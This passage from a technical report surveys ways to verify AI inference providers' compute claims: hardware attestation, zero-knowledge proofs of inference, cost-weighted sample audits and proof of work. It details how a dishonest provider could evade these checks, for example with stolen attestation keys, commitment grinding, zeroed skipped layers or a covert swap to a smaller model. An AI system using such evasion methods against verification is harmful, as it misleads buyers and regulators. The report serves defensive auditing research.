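The meter would also need to count padding tokens separately. Duddu and He make the model generate a fixed number of tokens for every request, so that an observer can't infer an answer's length from how long it takes. The GPU does the work of generating the padding, but a cost table that counts only delivered tokens would leave that work out.

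### When the provider owns the machine

All of this evidence is reliable only if nobody else can sign with the chip's key. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers published attacks that recovered attestation keys from some processors. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000. One such attack, TEE.fail, affects recent server processors from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying it also breaks NVIDIA's GPU attestation, which relies on the processor's confidential VM.

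A provider with a stolen key could run the 8B model on an unprotected machine and sign a report that describes the audited software. The provider could then easily fake that software's signatures too, and the buyer's checks would all pass.

The makers say their products were never meant to stop physical attacks of this type. Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), states that the research does not change the company's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned to issue mitigations.

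That is a reasonable position for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company, which controls access to the building and would risk its reputation by attacking its own customers. It is much less reassuring for compute attestation, where the suspected party often owns the machine and can open it in private. Networks that rent GPUs from strangers are especially exposed to this risk.

Rezabek and colleagues propose that the provider also prove whose data centre the machine is in. Their method adds a report from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that records what the host machine loaded. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and Intel certifies the processor. The verifier checks that measurements in the two reports match, which is meant to stop a provider from combining a processor report from one machine with a TPM report from another.

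The prototype runs on Google Cloud with Intel TDX. The method doesn't yet work on AMD's system because that system measures software only at launch. If the link to the TPM fails, the verifier still has the ordinary TEE evidence.

The method identifies the company responsible for the hardware but not the hardware's location. It works when the AI provider rents from a cloud company that has no interest in helping it cheat. A provider that owns its data centre would be certifying itself, so the buyer would need other evidence, such as an independent inspection of the site.

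### Who the verifier still has to trust

The verifier has to trust that the chip makers protect their signing keys and designed the isolation correctly. Outsiders have trouble checking the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), for example, describes a proprietary system without public specifications.

Verification also depends on the makers' servers. If NVIDIA signed reference values for faulty firmware, verifiers would accept that firmware. If NVIDIA's verification service is down, Intel's joint service returns an error. Intel also offers a local verifier, but it still relies on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status. NVIDIA says its attestation service collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity, so using it could reveal inspections that an auditor wants to keep secret.

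Proof of location doesn't remove the risk from whoever controls the building, because the proof depends on the cloud company's honesty. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) notes that collusion is less likely when the chip maker and the cloud operator are separate companies. Cloud companies increasingly make their own chips, which removes this safeguard.

Someone also has to audit the software because, as the Trusted Computing Group points out, a software hash is meaningful only when tied to something like an audit. The group suggests either doing a single audit that all customers can rely on or publishing the deployed programs with a transparency log, a public record that nobody can change without being noticed. The log stops an operator from hiding a malicious version, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has read the code.

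For the 1,000 requests, the auditor would need to confirm that the software hashes the weights it actually loads, that it records any quantization, and that the operator cannot log in and submit its own text for signing. If the software meters its work, the auditor should test the counts on jobs of known size, including some with cached prompts. Every update changes the software's hash, so the auditor has to review the changes before verifiers accept the new version.

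## Checking with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust a chip maker or whoever controls the data centre. The provider sends a proof with its answer, and anyone can check it later on an ordinary processor without seeing the weights. Solberg (2026) argues in *Sable* that a proof relies only on cryptographic assumptions, while hardware, re-execution and fingerprints all require some further trust.

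In *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026), the public statement consists of the model's architecture, the input, the output and a commitment to the weights. The verifier accepts if there exist weights that match the commitment and make that architecture produce that output from that input. In the running example, the architecture is the layout of the 70B model's 80 layers, the input is the 2,000-token prompt and the output is the 500-token answer.

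### From a forward pass to equations

A proof needs exact equations between integers, so the provider first replaces the model with a version that uses only integers. Each entry of a matrix product then gives an equation of the form c = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …. Rounding becomes an equation too. To divide 1,003 by 16 and round to the nearest integer, the provider adds 8, half of 16, and writes 1,011 = 16 × 63 + 3, which gives 63. It must also show that the remainder lies between 0 and 15. Otherwise, it could write 1,011 = 16 × 60 + 51 and claim that the result was 60. For functions such as exponentials, the provider shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table.

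The proof system does this arithmetic in a finite field, keeping only the remainder after dividing by a prime p. Solberg uses p = 2³¹ − 2²⁴ + 1, or about 2.13 billion, because GPUs handle numbers of this size quickly. Two integers that differ by p count as equal, so a false equation could pass. Sable therefore limits the size of every quantity. For instance, a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit numbers stays below 2²⁹, which is too small to wrap around.

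### One matrix product by hand

The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check a matrix product without repeating it. Suppose the prover claims that A times B equals C:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 50
```

1. The verifier picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2. It uses the 3 to blend the rows of C, multiplying the top row by 1 − 3 = −2 and the bottom row by 3, which gives (91, 106). It uses the 2 to blend these two numbers in the same way: −1 × 91 + 2 × 106 = 121.

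2. If C is right, the same blends of A's rows and B's columns must also lead to 121. They give (7, 8) and (7, 9), and 7 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 121. The prover now has to establish this sum.

3. The prover draws a straight line through each pair. The line 7 + t equals 7 at t = 0 and 8 at t = 1, and 7 + 2t does the same for 7 and 9. The prover multiplies the lines and sends the result, g(t) = 49 + 21t + 2t².

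4. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 49 + 72 = 121.

5. The verifier picks another random number, say t = 5, and finds g(5) = 204. The two lines at t = 5 are 12 and 17, and 12 × 17 = 204, so the verifier accepts.

If the prover had changed the 50 in C to 51, step 1 would have given 127. To pass step 4, the prover would need a different quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two values of t. A random t therefore exposes the lie unless it is one of those two. Sable draws these random numbers from an extended field with about 2¹²⁴ elements, so a cheating prover will almost certainly be caught. In practice, the prover gets the random numbers by hashing everything it has sent so far, so no verifier has to be online.

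For the 4,096 × 4,096 matrices above, the protocol takes 12 rounds because each round halves the length of the sum. A verifier that reads all three matrices needs a few operations for each of their 50 million entries, in total about a thousandth of the 137 billion operations in the multiplication. With commitments, the verifier doesn't need to read the matrices, because the prover supplies values such as the earlier 12 and 17 with evidence that they match the committed data.

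The prover's extra work for a matrix product also grows with the number of entries, so the products that make up most of the computation in inference take little extra work to prove, but other steps take more. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which adapts these methods to training, measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters on 512 tokens. Proving the multiplications by the weight matrices took 4 to 6 seconds, while proving softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, took 56% to 64% of the total time.

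### Committing to secret weights

The provider stores the weights in a redundant code and hashes the result into a Merkle tree. Each proof opens the tree at a few random positions, so the verifier can check that the prover used the committed weights. According to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026), this step takes about 39 minutes for the 400-billion-parameter model that Anthropic used to test FlashProve. Customers download a 6.5-megabyte commitment once.

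The openings can leak the weights unless the provider hides them with random values. Sable doesn't do this, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover every weight. That is harmless for the open 70B model, but it would reveal the weights of a closed one. FlashProve hides the weights, but one commitment supports proofs for only about 16 million requests.

The buyer needs to check the provider's commitment, because a provider that swapped in the 8B model could commit to that model instead. For an open model, anyone can recompute Sable's commitment from the published weights. The buyer also needs to convert its text to tokens itself and see any system prompt that the provider added. Otherwise, it may receive a valid proof for a different input.

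The program that checks the proof can also have bugs. Anthropic's team wrote machine-checked proofs that FlashProve's protocol is sound and hides the weights. The team also wrote a slow reference verifier in the same formal language. Pogorelec notes that the team does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code match.

### What a proof costs

In 2024, proving a GPT-2 computation with ZKML took about an hour on 128 virtual processors, according to *FlashProve-Next*. A year later, *zkGPT*, by Qu, Sun and colleagues, cut the time for GPT-2 to 21.8 seconds by introducing faster ways to prove both the matrix products and the other steps. But GPT-2 is hundreds of times smaller than the 70B model.

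zkLLM, also from 2024, reached larger models by using a GPU. It took 803 seconds on one A100 to prove Llama 2 13B, with a proof of about 200 kilobytes. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) gives the input length as 2,048 tokens. When *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* tested zkLLM on the 7B version, proving took 388 seconds and checking took 2.4.

Three systems from 2026 handle much larger models on a single GPU:

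| | Attestable, August | FlashProve, November | Sable, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma 4 31B | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B (17B active) | Qwen2.5-32B |
| Job | One text of 16K tokens | 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | One text of 4,096 tokens |
| GPU | H100 | H100 | RTX PRO 6000 |
| Proving speed | 53 tokens per second | About 110 tokens per second | 44 tokens per second (92.5 seconds) |
| Proof size | 4.4–7.9 MiB | 18.8 MB per request | 134.8 MiB |
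| Checking time | 0.16–0.65 seconds | 17 seconds on 24 threads | 19 seconds on one core |

FlashProve and Sable have public code and detailed technical reports, the first by Rinberg, Allain and colleagues and the second by Solberg. Attestable's numbers are harder to assess because they come from the company's blog, as reported in noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, which notes that Attestable had not named its proof system or published a security analysis. The ranges for proof size and checking time also cover a batch of four shorter texts.

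The only earlier proof of Llama 4 Maverick took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve needs about nine seconds per 1,000 tokens in a full batch. For a single request, its speed drops to 17 tokens per second, according to Razzaq (2026) in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*. Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM per parameter and token, though some of that gain must come from a newer GPU.

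Smaller research systems remain far behind. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took almost nine minutes on 32 processor threads to prove a run of the large version of GPT-2 on 16 tokens. *NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof of about 7 kilobytes for each layer, so many machines can work in parallel. Its complete measurements only cover layers up to 128 numbers wide, while the 70B model's layers are 8,192 wide.

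Even the fast systems take much longer to prove an answer than to compute it. *FlashProve-Next* puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the prefill time of the same model on eight H100s. Prefill only processes the prompt, and generating the answer takes longer, so the ratio to the total time to serve a request would be lower. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own serving software, a different baseline.

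The two systems' speeds also come with different guarantees. Solberg, comparing Sable with its rival FlashProve, reports that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard than greedy choice. FlashProve doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as if it were a complete, shorter reply. Sable checks every generated token, the random draws and the rule for when to stop.

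FlashProve is limited to 1,024 tokens, so it can't handle the 2,500-token requests in the running example. If Sable's proving time grew in proportion to parameters and tokens, each request would take about two minutes, and the batch of 1,000 would take about 34 hours on one GPU, or roughly $85 at the prices Solberg uses. Proving four requests together would save about a third. The buyer would still have to download well over 100 gigabytes of proofs and check them, which would take at least five hours on one core. Re-running the batch takes about six minutes at the idealised speed used earlier, so a buyer that can obtain the weights has little reason to ask for proofs of every request. The provider can answer immediately and later produce proofs for only the requests an auditor selects.

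### Integer proofs and floating-point answers

Commercial providers mostly serve models in floating point, but FlashProve and Sable prove the computation of an integer version. The two versions usually produce the same next token, but not always. Suppose the served model scores "so" slightly above "therefore", and the integer model scores "therefore" slightly above "so". The provider honestly sends "so", but no valid proof exists that the integer model produced this answer, because it would have produced "therefore".

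This happens often enough to matter. On a standard set of Wikipedia text, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B disagreed with the 16-bit model's top choice at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with its 16-bit original at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions on two sets of text. Agreement should be higher on text that the model wrote itself, because its top choice there usually leads the second by more. But even if each token had an independent 99.9% chance of matching, about 39% of 500-token answers would contain at least one mismatch.

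The straightforward solution is to serve the integer model. Solberg tested this on two Qwen3 models with about 30 billion parameters. Their scores stayed within 1.6 points of the 16-bit versions on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K. The loss may be acceptable, but the buyer should know which model it is getting. The receipt in the running example lists the number format as 16-bit, which would then be false. It should name the integer version and include a hash of its rounding rules and tables.

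Proofs can still fail when the provider serves the integer model, because some inputs push an intermediate value outside its permitted range and Sable's honest prover then has to stop. If the weights are open, the buyer can run the integer model and confirm the problem. Otherwise, the buyer can't tell whether the failure is honest or the provider swapped the model and is using rounding as an excuse. A contract should therefore limit how many proofs may fail, and scoring should give no proof-based credit to an answer that lacks a proof.

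Failure to produce a proof can also leak secrets. *FlashProve-Next* points out that whether a proof exists depends on hidden values inside the model, so someone who sends enough requests can learn about those values from the pattern of refusals. Its design instead accepts floating-point results within a rounding tolerance and proves only a sample of the computation.

### A correct proof does not measure effort

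Gong and colleagues showed that when the weights are secret, even a valid proof of the full computation does not establish that the provider did as much work as its declared model size implies. This matters for cost-weighted scoring because a provider could declare a large model, pass every check, and do the work of a much smaller one.

The problem is in the statement being proved, not in the cryptography. The verifier accepts if suitable weights exist, and a provider with secret weights has considerable freedom in choosing them. The statement does not specify how much computation the provider needed to reach the output.

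Gong and colleagues found that popular explanations misstate what a zero-knowledge proof shows. They quote Ledger, a maker of cryptocurrency hardware wallets, which writes in its glossary that such a proof confirms "that a certain computation has been done". Someone designing a score on that basis would multiply the declared parameter count by the number of tokens and treat the proof as evidence that this much computation was done. If the model is secret, the provider chose the declared parameter count, so it could set how much credit it receives per token.

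**Public weights** are the best remedy. In the running example, the buyer or an auditor can recompute the commitment from the weights the model's developer published, so the provider can't choose weights to suit itself. Gong and colleagues exclude public-weight models from their attack. A new proof for a new prompt is then fairly good evidence that someone did the computation, since the prover needs the intermediate values to construct it. The provider may still have reused a stored prompt or bought the proof from another company. With greedy decoding, it can also resend an old proof when a buyer repeats a prompt. Solberg calls this harmless, but a score that measures work would have to exclude the repeated proof.

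**A commitment tied to an independently tested model** is the main option when the weights are closed. An evaluator sends test questions, and the provider returns answers with proofs under a particular commitment. The evaluator publishes the results with that commitment, and customers later accept only proofs that use it, so the provider can't pass the test with a strong model and then serve a weaker one. Constantin lists this among the uses Anthropic sees for FlashProve.

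Such a test shows how capable the committed model is but not how much computation it needs. As Gong and colleagues note, performance does not rise in step with parameter count, so an auditor can't infer a model's size from its test results. Timing the model isn't enough either, because an auditor who runs the declared architecture in the usual way will do all the computation that the provider may be avoiding. An auditor with access to the weights could inspect them for signs that the model is effectively smaller than declared, though there is no published standard for doing so.

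Without such an inspection, a conservative cost table could give a closed model the rate of the smallest public model that performs as well on the same tests. Some honest providers would receive too little credit for their work, but providers could no longer earn more by declaring a larger model.

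## Checking a sample drawn in proportion to cost

Full proofs and full reruns take so much computation that a verifier will often check only some of a job's steps. If every step is equally likely to be checked, a provider can fake one computationally large step and hope that the verifier checks only smaller ones. Cost-weighted sampling selects steps in proportion to their reference cost in FLOPs, so the steps that would save the provider the most computation if faked are also the most likely to be checked.

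Financial auditors have long used the same idea, which they call monetary-unit sampling. To test $10 million of recorded sales, an auditor treats them as 10 million dollars, draws some at random and examines the invoice each belongs to. On any draw, a $50,000 invoice is 1,000 times as likely to come up as a $50 one. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530 Audit Sampling* (2022), the Irish regulator's version of an international standard, notes that this method directs effort to the larger items and can reduce the sample size.

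The US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2026) recommends the method in its audit manual when the main worry is overstatement, errors are rare, and no item can be wrong by more than its recorded amount. An inflated compute claim fits well, since a provider can't overstate a block of work by more than the full cost claimed for it. The method can't find items missing from the books, because it samples only recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, GAO has auditors start from a separate list, such as a shipping log. A regulator looking for undeclared computation also needs a separate source.

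### The chance of missing a fake

Suppose a job has 100 blocks. One takes 99 units of compute and the other 99 take one unit each, so the large block accounts for half the total. If the provider fakes the large block, a verifier that checks five different blocks chosen at random finds the fake 5% of the time. A verifier that samples in proportion to cost picks five units of compute at random and checks the blocks that contain them. It finds the fake 97% of the time, because it misses only if all five units fall in the other half, which happens with probability (1/2)⁵, or about 3%.

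More generally, let σ be the share of the total cost that belongs to bad blocks. One draw misses them with probability 1 − σ, and k independent draws all miss with probability (1 − σ)ᵏ. The chance of detection is therefore

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

The number of blocks doesn't appear in the formula, so a provider gains nothing by spreading its cheating over many small blocks. A verifier needs 14 draws for a 95% chance of detection if the bad share is 20%, and 299 if it is 1%.

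Weighting the sample by cost helps only when requests differ in cost, as in a batch that mixes short and long requests. In the running example, all 1,000 requests have the same reference cost, so drawing whole requests in proportion to cost is the same as drawing them with equal probability.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) describes a system that splits a run of Llama 2 70B into 163 blocks, always proves the first and last, and draws three of the other 161 with equal probability. If one of those 161 blocks is bad, an audit has a 3/161 (1.9%) chance of drawing it, and it would take 160 independent audits to reach 95%. Weighting the draws by cost would not change these odds much, because no block accounts for more than about 1% of the model's cost. For the same reason, a provider that fakes only one block saves at most about 1%.

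### What a clean sample establishes

If n draws find nothing wrong, the verifier can turn the formula round and ask how large the bad share could still be. A bad share of σ would produce a clean sample with probability (1 − σ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving gives

σ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 300 clean draws, the verifier can say with 95% confidence that the bad share is no more than about 1%. For the batch of 1,000 requests, that is 3.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or the cost of ten requests. The approximation is poor for very small samples. Five clean draws give a limit of 45%, not 60%.

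GAO uses nearly the same number when it tests compliance with laws and contracts. Its auditors need 58 items with no errors to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%, and the approximation gives 60. An ordinary error bar would be useless here because a sample without errors has no variation, so the bar would have zero width.

An error raises the upper limit that a sample can support, so keeping the same limit takes a larger sample. At 90% confidence and a 5% limit, GAO's table requires 45 items if none is wrong, 78 if one is and 105 if two are. Under the manual, auditors should not add items after a bad result and then consult the same table, which would give a bad set of records a second chance to pass by luck. They should also count an item as wrong if they can't examine it. A compute audit needs the same rule, or a provider could avoid detection by failing to produce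 the records of the blocks it faked.

### Fixing the records before the draw

The formula assumes that the provider committed to the inputs and outputs of every block before it learned which blocks the verifier would check. Proof systems often make the random choice by hashing the provider's commitment. The provider can then alter a faked value, commit again, look at the new draw and repeat until the draw includes no faked block. Lim and Yong measured this attack on GPT-2 at 12.5 milliseconds per attempt. At that speed, a provider would need an average of about 0.4 seconds to avoid detection with the five draws in the 100-block example, and less than four hours with twenty draws.

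One solution is for the buyer, or a public source of randomness, to supply the random choice after the provider's commitment is on record. Only one commitment per request may count, because a provider that registered several could later pick the one with the most favorable draw. The other solution is to make so many draws that even a vast number of attempts to get a favorable result would fail.

### A proof built on cost-weighted draws

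*FlashProve-Next*, published in November 2026, supports both solutions. It is the work of an independent researcher, Liang Song, and not of the Anthropic team behind FlashProve. It is meant for closed models, so the proof hides the weights and even which blocks the draw selected. It works as follows:

1. Before serving customers, the provider publishes a commitment to the weights, number formats, hidden prompts, token-selection rule and the cost of each kind of block.

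2. The model answers requests normally in floating point, while the serving software records the inputs to every matrix multiplication and attention step, along with other intermediate values.

3. After the answer, the provider commits to these records and to a list of blocks with a running total of their costs. The proof shows that only this list fits the committed model and the request. The provider therefore can't leave out a bad block, repeat a good one or change a price.

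4. Random numbers pick units of cost, and the running total shows which block each unit belongs to. Further random numbers pick generated tokens.

5. For each selected block, the proof recomputes the output from the recorded input and compares it with the recorded output. For each selected token, it checks that the committed rule could have produced that token.

The prover never declares costs for an individual job, but for a closed model the provider writes the original cost table. A table written by the provider is good enough for choosing blocks to check, but not for scoring. *FlashProve-Next* counts a cached prompt at full cost because the answer depends on it, whereas the scoring table above gives it zero. Rejected draft tokens don't enter the pool, so a provider can't use them to dilute its bad blocks.

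### How much rounding to allow

Each recomputation starts from the input that the serving software recorded, so rounding errors from earlier blocks don't accumulate. The tolerance still has to depend on the numbers involved. Suppose a sum is 100 − 99 and a 16-bit format may have rounded each term by up to one part in 256. The result is 1, but the error could be almost 0.8. A fixed tolerance of a few percent could reject an honest provider here, but raising it to 80% would let through a lot of cheating elsewhere. The design therefore sets a separate limit for each output, calculated from the error bounds the provider committed to for each operation.

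This only works for small blocks. When Song tried to check a whole layer of the model Qwen3-0.6B, the guaranteed error limit was typically about 10⁸⁷ times the change the layer makes. Almost any output would have passed, so the software has to record every multiplication separately.

### Separate draws for the prompt and the answer

If all blocks are sampled from a single pool, a provider can use a different model for the entire answer and sometimes escape detection. In a request with 10,000 prompt tokens and 500 generated tokens, generation accounts for about 5% of the cost, so a provider could generate the whole answer with a model that takes less compute and still keep the incorrect share of the work around 5%. With 105 draws from one pool, about one attempt in 170 would miss every generated token, and a provider that could retry would soon pass the check. Generation is also where the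 provider would save the most machine time, despite its small share of the cost.

Auditors handle this by dividing the population into groups called strata. IAASA gives the example of an account in which 20% of the items make up 90% of the value. The auditor may sample those items, but has to reach a separate conclusion about the remaining 10% of the value. *FlashProve-Next* likewise draws blocks separately from a prompt pool and a generation pool. Swapping the model during generation then makes every block in the generation pool bad. The running example also needs separate pools, because generation is only 20% of the cost of each request.

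A third pool contains generated tokens, and the check on each is whether the model would have chosen it. Fingerprints such as TOPLOC miss tokens that the 8B model generated and the 70B model would not have chosen, but this check counts them as violations. If the 70B model would have chosen all of the 8B model's tokens, the provider has in effect done speculative decoding, which the design allows.

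### Faults in earlier steps

A provider can exploit all-zero inputs here too, by skipping a layer and recording zeros as the inputs to its multiplications, which then all pass the check. Song tested a version of Qwen3-0.6B that skipped every other layer in this way. It saved 38% of the computation, but the bad blocks accounted for only 0.01% of the cost.

The design now also counts a selected block as bad if any step that feeds it, up to three steps back, is bad. The paper gives two figures for the bad share after this change, 98.7% in its results table and 38% in its text. Either is a large improvement, but only 98.7% is above the default threshold of 50%.

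Tracing a fault back three steps is not always enough. In an 80-layer model, a provider could replace the prompt's intermediate values with zeros after the sixth layer. Song estimates that this would avoid 92% of the prompt's computation while keeping the bad share near 4%. Tracing faults back to the start would catch it, but would multiply the work of proving roughly by the number of layers, so the design leaves this attack out of scope as too exotic. That is reasonable when customers pay for good answers, which the attack might well ruin, but a provider that earns credit for computation has more reason to try it.

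### How many draws, and what gets through

The number of draws depends on the threshold s, the number of attempts Q that a cheating provider might make over the life of the service, and the acceptable chance ε that any of them succeeds. Half of ε is set aside for other parts of the proof, so the number of draws k from each pool must satisfy

Q(1 − s)ᵏ ≤ ε/2.

With s = 0.5, Q = 2⁶⁴ and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰, this gives k = 105. Lower thresholds need many more draws:

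| Threshold for the bad share | Draws per pool | Draws in all three pools |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 105 | 315 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 |
| 20% | 327 | 981 |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 |

If an outsider supplies the random seed, the design allows for only 2³⁰ attempts and accepts a risk of about one in a million. It then needs 51 draws per pool, or 153 in total.

The proof shows only that the bad share of each pool is below the threshold, so the scheme allows cheating below that level by design. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half the computation in a pool on every response, and the proved statement would still be true.

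In practice such a provider would struggle to produce the proof, because one bad block in the sample invalidates it. If 49% of a pool were bad, the probability that 105 draws would all miss the bad blocks is about 2 × 10⁻³¹. The check is weaker against small amounts of cheating. A provider that fakes 1% of the cost gets past 105 draws 35% of the time, so it needs about three attempts on average. An outside seed and a single commitment per request prevent those retries. Clean draws from different responses then add up, and ten clean responses would bound the average bad share in a pool at about 0.3%.

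Even a perfect proof shows only that the provider has a valid trace, meaning a set of records consistent with the committed model. It doesn't show which machine produced the trace, so the provider could have bought it from another company. Making the trace afterwards wouldn't save the provider any computation, since it takes at least as much as answering honestly, and the buyer's nonce prevents the provider from reusing an old answer.

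### Test results and gaps

In tests on two small models, none of 392,928 honest blocks fell outside the tolerance. Further tests on five models with up to 30 billion parameters found no false rejections among 1.85 million blocks. By the 3/n rule, however, zero failures in 1.85 million blocks is compatible with a failure rate of 1.6 per million, and a proof with 315 draws checks at least 315 blocks. An honest provider might therefore fail about once in 2,000 proofs, while the design's target is about once in a million. To reach that target, *FlashProve-Next* assumes that the GPU software always respects its committed error bounds.

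Ordinary software doesn't always stay within the limit. With a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, 2,268 of 3,024 tested rows in some of the prompt-phase multiplications exceeded the limit, by as much as 31 times. Using more precise sums fixed this. Together with more precise token scores, this change reduced throughput by 1% to 3%.

In an end-to-end test with only 12 draws, the verifier accepted the honest run and rejected all 13 attacks, which included altered weights, a 4-bit copy, skipped layers and an edited reply. The system was weaker on mixture-of-experts models. When the provider sent a single token to the wrong expert, a separate check detected the error 11.5% of the time on one model and 38% on another.

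Proving is still slow. For Qwen3-0.6B, a proof with 153 draws and an outside seed took 450 seconds on one GPU, or 570 seconds with preparation. That is about 103 times as long as answering the request. The proof is 8 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 11 seconds. An earlier version with all 315 draws took 3,878 seconds on a smaller GPU and traced faults back only one step. The largest model with a proof of a full reply has 4 billion parameters, but that proof used six draws, far too few for the stated guarantee.

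Recording the intermediate values also slows serving. On the 4-billion-parameter model, the latest version reduced throughput by 1% to 13%, and only one of six settings met the target of 3% or less.

The paper is open about what is missing:

- The proof that the newer, faster software keeps the weights secret is incomplete.
- Song checked much of the mathematics by computer, but has not formally linked it to the code that builds the proofs.
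- Some newer types of attention have no proven error bound yet.
- With long texts, a provider can ignore earlier tokens that barely affect the result and stay within the rounding tolerance. In the worst case tested, this saved up to 15% of the computation at 4,096 tokens and 55% at 32,768. Recording one more number per token in each part of the attention step reduced these figures to 8% and 37%.
- For models with 30 billion parameters or more, the plan still depends on proving no more than 1% of responses.

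### Auditing whole requests

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, sample requests instead of blocks. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer and sends a request. The provider returns its answer with a commitment to the scores used to choose each token. The auditor reveals itself and demands a proof only after receiving both.

The proof reruns the request with a high-precision version of the committed model, following the same tokens, and measures how much the two sets of next-token probabilities differ. A distance of 0.1 means 10% of the probability would have to move from some tokens to others to make the two sets match. In honest runs of Llama 3 70B, 0.017% of tokens exceeded that distance. The figure was 1.7% for an 8-bit copy and 11% when the 8B model replaced the 70B one. The auditor flags a request if too many of its tokens exceed a chosen distance.

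This directly tested the swap in the running example. The audit flagged 42% of the swapped answers to school maths problems and 95% to 99% of the swapped answers to two sets of factual questions. It flagged only 5% to 10% of answers from the 8-bit copy, and as few as 1.3% for another model. Guo and colleagues estimated that there would be fewer than one false alarm per 100,000 requests. They extrapolated this rate from a statistical model because no honest request in the tests raised an alarm.

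Repeating a weak test can make it useful. If a provider cheats on a share α of requests and the test flags a share d of those, each audit has probability αd of catching the cheating. By the 3/n rule, the auditor needs about 3/(αd) audits for a 95% chance of at least one flag. With cheating on 10% of requests and a 1% detection rate, the auditor needs about 3,000 audits. For the 8B swap on maths problems, about 70 would be enough.

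Guo and colleagues suggest running about 3,000 audits a day and allowing up to three flags, which keeps the daily risk of rejecting an honest provider below one in 10 million. At the 1% detection rate, a provider that cheated on 10% of requests would fail on at least 30% of days. Its chance of passing every day for a month would be about two in 100,000.

The commitments reduced serving throughput by 0.3% to 1%. The proofs took 400 to 900 times as long as ordinary inference, which matters little if the auditor requests very few. The prototype generated the proofs in a TEE on an Intel processor, so the tested version relies on trusted hardware, although the framework could use zero-knowledge proofs instead.

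The method also assumes that the provider can't tell the auditor from a real customer and that it cheats on at least 10% of requests. But if 5% of requests are very long and account for half of the provider's computation, the provider could cheat on all of them and stay below 10%. The auditor could solve both problems by sampling real customers' requests in proportion to the computation they used, after the provider has committed to its records. The provider wouldn't know in advance which requests would be checked, and those that used the most computation would be the most likely to be chosen.

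### Drawing from the 1,000 requests

No published system applies cost-weighted draws to the running example, but the buyer could combine these methods. The model's weights are open, so the buyer can recompute the selected blocks itself and doesn't need a zero-knowledge proof.

The provider first commits to the records of the whole batch, and the buyer then reveals a random seed. Each draw selects a request in proportion to its cost, then a block within that request in proportion to the block's cost. If the batch costs C, the request costs R and the block costs b, the chance of selecting that block is (R/C) × (b/R) = b/C. This is the same as drawing directly from all the blocks in the batch in proportion to cost. The buyer should make 300 draws for the prompts and another 300 for the answers. If every sampled block is clean, bad blocks account for at most about 1% of the cost in each pool,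 with 95% confidence for each pool and at least 90% for both together.

Recomputing 600 small blocks takes very little work, but the provider has to keep the records until the draw. The formula in *FlashProve-Next* gives about 13 megabytes of records per token for a 70B model with typical dimensions at 16 bits, or 32 terabytes for the batch. Settling the batch in groups of ten requests, with three draws from each pool per group, would be more practical. The provider would then hold about 320 gigabytes at a time, and the buyer would still get 300 draws from each pool in total.

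## Proving that work was spent

A clean sample shows that the provider's records fit the committed model. Proof of work measures the amount of computation more directly. The prover searches for rare results that it can find only by trial and error, and the number of results it finds gives a rough estimate of how many attempts it made.

### Counting rare hits

In 1992, Dwork and Naor proposed discouraging junk email by requiring the sender to compute a moderately hard function for every message, as Komargodski and Weinstein (2026) recount in *Proofs of Useful Work from Arbitrary Matrix Multiplication*. Someone who sends ten emails a day would hardly notice, but someone who sends ten million would need a lot of computers.

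Hashcash, which Adam Back introduced in 1997, is a very simple version:

1. The verifier sends a random challenge, σ.
2. The prover tries one string x after another until the hash of σ followed by x begins with t zero bits.
3. The verifier computes that one hash and counts the zeros.

Each try succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵗ, so a hit takes 2ᵗ tries on average. With t = 20, the prover needs about a million tries and the verifier needs one. The challenge has to be fresh, or the prover could spend weeks collecting hits in advance.

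A single hit is weak evidence, because a prover that does only a tenth of the expected work still finds one 9.5% of the time. If the prover returns k different hits for one challenge, the verifier can estimate that it made k × 2ᵗ tries, with a typical error of 1/√k, which is 10% for 100 hits and 1% for 10,000.

The count can also be too low because the prover can withhold some of its hits. This rarely matters when hits earn money, but it is a serious problem for a regulator, because an operator that wants to look idle can report no hits.

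Bitcoin pays miners for hits in a similar puzzle. The hashing has no use beyond securing the network, and Komargodski and Weinstein say it consumes over 2% of US electricity. Hashing is also a poor measure of AI capacity, because miners use chips built for it.

### Making matrix multiplication the puzzle

To make the work useful, the puzzle itself has to be the useful computation. If provers were asked to do a customer's job and solve a separate hash puzzle alongside it, a cheat could skip the job and have the same chance of solving the puzzle with less work.

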